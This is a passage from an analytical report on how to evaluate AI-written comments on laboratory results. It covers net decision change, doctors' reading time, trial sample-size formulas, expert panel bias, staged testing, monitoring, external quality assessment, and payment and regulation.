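| Net | +20 | +6 | −3 | +23 | −4 |

The advice improves 23 more decisions than it spoils, but it does slightly more harm than good because four of its mistakes are severe.

That conclusion depends on the weights. If moderate harm counted 3 times as much as mild harm and severe harm 9 times as much, the weighted total would be +11. No experiment can establish the right weights, because they express how much worse people consider one harm than another. Evaluators should choose them before seeing the results, ideally with patients' help, and publish the unweighted counts so that others can apply their own.

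### Time, needless comments and patient outcomes

Net decision change also leaves out the effort doctors spend on the advice. Suppose a laboratory issues 1,000 reports. An AI system comments on all of them and corrects 30 decisions, while a specialist comments on 100 and corrects 20. If doctors take 15 seconds to read a comment, they spend 500 seconds reading for each decision the AI system corrects and 75 seconds for each one the specialist corrects.

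| | AI | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 1,000 | 100 |
| Decisions corrected | 30 | 20 |
| Comments per corrected decision | 33 | 5 |
| Doctors' reading time per corrected decision | 8.3 minutes | 1.25 minutes |

The AI corrects more decisions, but doctors have to read 33 comments for each correction. They may well stop reading, as Mallorie and colleagues suspected of GPs in Buckinghamshire. An AI system that commented only when needed could keep most of its 30 corrections and take doctors much less time to read. The specialist's time and any delay to the report while somebody writes the comment also matter.

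An evaluation should report turnaround time alongside errors. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad describe software that checks results before a laboratory releases them. In one test, it cut median turnaround from 89 to 68 minutes, with a false-negative rate of 0.62%. They want such studies to report needless holds and wrongful releases separately, because a needless hold delays a correct result, while a wrongful release may send a doctor an incorrect one. Judging whether saving 21 minutes justified the wrongful releases would require knowing what happened to those patients.

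Patient outcomes are the best check on the panel's opinions, provided the advice could plausibly affect them within the time available. When a potassium result is doubtful, evaluators can record whether the patient had a new sample taken the same day, what the new result was, and whether treatment began before it arrived. For advice about thyroxine, they can count the days until TSH returns to the normal range, which would reveal delays that a median TSH would not show. Deaths and hospital admissions matter more to patients but are too rare to show the effect of most comments, so they serve mainly as a warning of serious harm.

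### How many patients and doctors?

The number of patients needed depends mostly on the size of the improvement. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and a 5% chance of announcing one that doesn't exist. For two groups with shares of good decisions *p*₁ and *p*₂,

patients per group ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

This gives about 68 patients per group to detect a rise from 47% to 70%, as in the Dutch trial. Detecting a rise from 83% to 88%, in a setting where doctors already do well, takes about 774 per group.

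These figures assume that every decision is independent, but one doctor's decisions resemble one another. Evaluators also have to assign whole doctors or practices to each version of the report, because a doctor who learns something from a comment on one patient will use it for the next. The intracluster correlation measures how alike one doctor's decisions are, from 0 (no more alike than anyone's) to 1 (identical). With *m* patients per doctor, the trial has to be larger by a factor of

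1 + (*m* − 1) × intracluster correlation

For 20 patients per doctor and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95.

| Good decisions without and with advice | Patients per group if independent | Patients per group at 20 per doctor | Doctors per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% and 70% | 68 | 133 | 7 |
| 83% and 88% | 774 | 1,509 | 76 |

Seven doctors per group is too few in practice, because one unusually good doctor could skew the result. More doctors with fewer patients each would be better. With five patients per doctor, the factor falls to 1.2, and the trial in the top row needs about 82 patients and 17 doctors per group.

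If evaluators test AI comments against each of the other three versions and apply the usual correction for three comparisons, they need about a third more patients in each group. Showing that AI is nearly as good as a specialist also requires many patients. If both lead to good decisions 88% of the time, evaluators need about 663 independent patients per group to rule out that AI is more than 5 percentage points worse.

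Including patients who need no advice can make a trial much larger than necessary. If comments on the dose applied to only 12% of patients, roughly as in Buckinghamshire, a 5-point gain among them would be 0.6 points overall, and detecting it would take roughly 60,000 patients per group. Evaluators would need far fewer patients if they first picked out the reports that might need a comment and randomised only those. They would have to screen about 6,450 reports to find 774 of them. As in the Dutch trial, the result would then apply only to reports like the ones selected.

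Paired vignettes need fewer cases than a parallel-group trial because each doctor serves as their own comparison. If advice corrects 8 decisions in 100 and makes 3 correct ones wrong, about 343 paired decisions are enough to detect the 5-point gain. A parallel-group trial would need about 1,548 patients across its two groups. Both figures assume independent decisions, so the real numbers would be higher.

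### Can experts judge the decisions?

A panel has to judge which decisions were good, and experts disagree, as they did about the plans in Kano. A critic could reasonably say that net decision change measures the panel's preferences.

Some of this is random error, which makes advice look less effective than it is. If a panel misjudges one decision in ten at random, a true difference of 23 points between two groups shrinks to about 18. In a paired study, if the panel rates a doctor's first and second plans separately and misjudges 10% of them at random, 18% of the unchanged decisions will appear to have changed, half for the better and half for the worse. These false changes cancel out in the net change, but they make the counts of corrected and spoiled decisions too high. Evaluators can avoid this by having the panel rate each distinct plan only once, so that an unchanged plan always gets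 the same rating.

A shared bias is harder to remove. A panel of laboratory specialists may favour the advice that laboratory specialists give, so the panel should include doctors who treat such patients, as the Dutch panel did. Members should rate the plans before discussing them, without knowing which plans were made after advice, and evaluators should publish how often the members agreed. Where the facts can be established, evaluators should rely on them over the panel's opinion. For example, a new sample can show whether the woman's potassium was really high.

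If two sensible panels still reach different conclusions, as in Kano, the honest course is to report both. That is uncomfortable, but a single accuracy score only hides the disagreement, because its answer key treats one conclusion as correct.

Judging the doctor's decisions instead of the AI's comments removes a well-known bias toward long, fluent answers. Li and colleagues note that overall ratings of an AI answer may reflect its fluency and length as well as its content. On CardioBench's questions about communicating with patients, the models' overall quality scores and their scores for covering the key points differed by 52.7 points out of 100. A panel that sees only the doctor's final plan can't be swayed by the AI's prose. Long comments then gain nothing unless they help the doctor, and the extra reading time counts against them.

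### Testing in stages

Evaluators can't run a full trial of every new version of a model, but they can run cheap tests first and reserve the expensive ones for promising systems.

1. **Stored cases.** The AI comments on all the test cases, and specialists look for dangerous advice. Most unsuitable systems should fail here.
2. **Silent running.** The AI comments on new reports as they arrive, but no doctor sees the comments and they affect no patient. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad recommend this step because it reveals false alerts and the amount of checking that staff would have to do.
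3. **Paired vignettes.** Doctors decide on written cases before and after the advice.
4. **A randomised trial.** Doctors use the comments in real care, with the result alone or the laboratory's current comments as the comparison.
5. **Monitoring.** The laboratory keeps checking a sample of comments and what doctors did with them.

When the developer updates the model, the AI can comment on all the stored cases again within hours. Specialists then compare the old and new comments. If the advice differs in substance on 60 of 400 cases, doctors need to repeat the vignettes for those 60. They also need to repeat a random sample of the rest, in case changes in wording matter more than the specialists expected. A new trial is needed only if the advice has changed greatly, or if the laboratory wants to use the AI for a new purpose or for different doctors.

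This is a compromise. The way doctors respond to comments on their screens probably changes slowly, so a trial of last year's model is still good evidence about that. The trial is weaker evidence about the mistakes in this year's comments. The earlier stages can find many of those mistakes but can't show how doctors will react to a new kind of error.

Even if the model stays the same, the laboratory can also change the numbers it receives by introducing a new analyser, a different batch of reagents or a new reference range. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad suggest testing for this by shifting the results by realistic amounts. Yesil and colleagues did so with a model that predicts sepsis, using 26 combinations of plausible measurement errors. The model's performance varied, although the differences they compared weren't statistically significant. The equivalent test for an AI adviser would check whether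 its advice changes when a potassium result moves by no more than the analyser's normal error.

Test cases also become less useful once they are public, because they may end up in a model's training data. Evaluators therefore need to keep most of them private and replace some every year.

### Monitoring in use

Over time, an AI's influence on people's decisions can make it look better than it is. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad describe a system whose classifications influenced human staff. The staff's decisions then became training data for the next version and affected how accurate that version appeared. The same could happen with an AI's comments if evaluators treated GPs' decisions as the correct answers when those GPs had followed the AI. A laboratory therefore needs some cases that people have judged without seeing the AI's comment.

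Some of the monitoring can be automatic. When a comment calls for a new sample, the laboratory's computer can check whether one arrived and whether its result differed from the first. A fall in the share of suspicions confirmed this way suggests that the AI is raising more false alarms. Each month, specialists can review a random sample of the other comments and of the reports on which the AI made no comment, since otherwise nobody would find its omissions.

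Specialists would have to review many comments to rule out rare dangerous advice. If they review 300 comments and find no dangerous advice, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%.

A laboratory could also keep withholding some AI comments at random, so that it always has a comparison group. This would detect a loss of value sooner than any review of the comments. Withholding comments is acceptable only where their benefit is in real doubt, as with routine comments on thyroid results, and never when a potassium sample may be contaminated.

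### External quality assessment for AI

A laboratory that tests its own AI may be too lenient, and it can't tell whether other laboratories' systems do better. External quality assessment deals with both problems for ordinary tests. In July 2026, the US-based Association for Diagnostics and Laboratory Medicine (ADLM) called for similar programmes for AI in its policy brief *Artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine* (Clarke, Bunch and colleagues, 2026). The brief's eleven recommendations also include independent testing at each institution before use, continuous monitoring afterwards, and more research on whether AI helps patients, including trials in ordinary practice.

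Clarke and colleagues argue that laboratories should help to oversee AI throughout healthcare, because they already validate tests, monitor them and advise doctors on their limits. The argument is reasonable, though their profession would gain influence and work if policymakers accepted it. Clarke and colleagues also want evaluations to go beyond technical accuracy, but they don't specify how an external programme should score advice, so a programme could fully follow their recommendation and still grade only the AI's answers.

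The existing schemes that assess specialists' comments would be a natural starting point, because an AI system could enter as one more participant. But the 10 to 24 cases a year suggested for these schemes are too few to test safety. If an AI gives dangerous advice in 2% of cases, there is only a 38% chance that 24 cases will include even one example, and it takes 149 cases to raise that chance to 95%. An AI can comment on 149 cases in minutes, so the limit is the time experts need to mark the comments. Organisers could reduce that time by asking experts to check every comment quickly for dangerous advice and mark only a sample in full.

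Each laboratory should enter its own installation, with its own instructions, reference ranges and access to records, because the same model may give different advice at two hospitals. If many laboratories use one model, their combined results would also expose shared faults that no single laboratory could detect.

Assessment schemes for related technology are at an early stage. Mitchell's *The challenges of creating an EQA scheme for digital pathology* describes a British scheme that was still in a pre-pilot phase and covered digital pathology rather than AI advice. The College of American Pathologists (CAP, 2026) announced ten new assessment programmes for 2027 and promoted them as support for infectious disease detection, precision medicine and transfusion safety.

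### Who pays for better decisions?

The full evaluation would be expensive. A four-group trial able to detect a rise from 83% to 88% would need about 6,000 patients. If three experts each spent five minutes on every patient's record, judging the decisions alone would take about 1,500 hours. Two experts could judge every record, with a third judging only the cases on which they disagree. That would take less time, but the evaluation would still require paying the experts, doctors and trial staff.

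An accuracy test alone may be enough for software that only takes a measurement. The silent stage and the vignettes cost much less than the trial and would still show whether a system makes many decisions worse.

Developers have little reason to pay for a trial if they can sell the product without one, and payment systems seldom reward the benefit a trial would measure. Clarke and colleagues point out that insurers usually pay laboratories for individual tests, which makes the value of interpretation hard to see. They want payment to depend on clinical value and to cover the cost of validating and monitoring AI. Otherwise, they warn, hospitals may have an incentive to install AI quickly and supervise it poorly. But insurers need evidence before they can pay for value, and Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that most of the available evidence is technical. An insurer could pay for a promising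 system provisionally while a trial gathers the missing evidence.

Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, is already changing how it pays for diagnostic software. CAP's *CMS proposes new payment framework for diagnostic software* (2026) describes a July proposal to create a separate category for such software and to move some analyses of laboratory data out of the laboratory fee schedule. A law firm's summary, Reed Smith's *CMS proposes an interim payment policy for software as a medical service*, describes the new payment categories as temporary. Muoio's *CMS’ final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B* (2026) reports that Medicare issued its final outpatient rule in early November. The details for software may have changed since the proposal.

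Medicare justified the proposal by arguing that once a laboratory has produced a result, a company that isn't a regulated laboratory can analyse it further. ADLM objected in a comment letter that results from different methods aren't always comparable, and that laboratory staff notice inconsistencies an algorithm may miss. It also asked who would validate and monitor these services. A company that received only the woman's potassium result of 6.3, without her calcium result or any contact with the nurse, would be unlikely to give her doctor good advice.

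### Who could require the evidence?

Regulators could ask for this evaluation before a product goes on sale. In the United States and the European Union, the rules depend on what the developer intends the software to do, so a product meant to advise doctors could face stricter requirements than one that sorts paperwork. According to Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, the US Food and Drug Administration also has guidance that lets a developer plan changes to an AI device in advance. The plan covers how the developer will validate each change and assess its effects. It could include repeating the paired vignettes, although Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad don't suggest that the agency expects this.

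Accreditation bodies inspect laboratories regularly, so they are better placed to check what happens after an update. ADLM's *Advancing laboratory medicine through consistent data and responsible oversight* says that US regulations already require laboratories to validate and monitor their test systems but don't explicitly mention AI. ADLM wants Congress to add AI to those requirements, but its position statement excludes generative AI, the kind that writes comments. Discoveries in Health Policy's *Revisited* (2026), a blog post that ChatGPT largely wrote, reports that CAP's accreditation rules already require laboratories to validate AI before using it for patients. Even if that is right, such validation normally shows only that the software performs as intended in the local laboratory, which it can do without improving any decisions.

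A future edition of ISO 15189 could make a small addition to its examples of quality indicators: the share of sampled decisions that advice corrected and the share that it spoiled, whether a person or an AI system wrote the advice.

Hospitals can require this evidence before they buy, without waiting for any of these bodies. That would also reveal which suppliers have none. Only about half of the approved AI products for routinely stained tissue slides had any publications on their development and testing, according to an article from Britain's Royal College of Pathologists. A hospital can run the silent stage on its own reports and ask a few dozen of its doctors to complete the vignettes. But it would struggle to recruit 76 doctors for each group of a trial, so a national health service, a large insurer or a group of hospitals would have to organise that stage.
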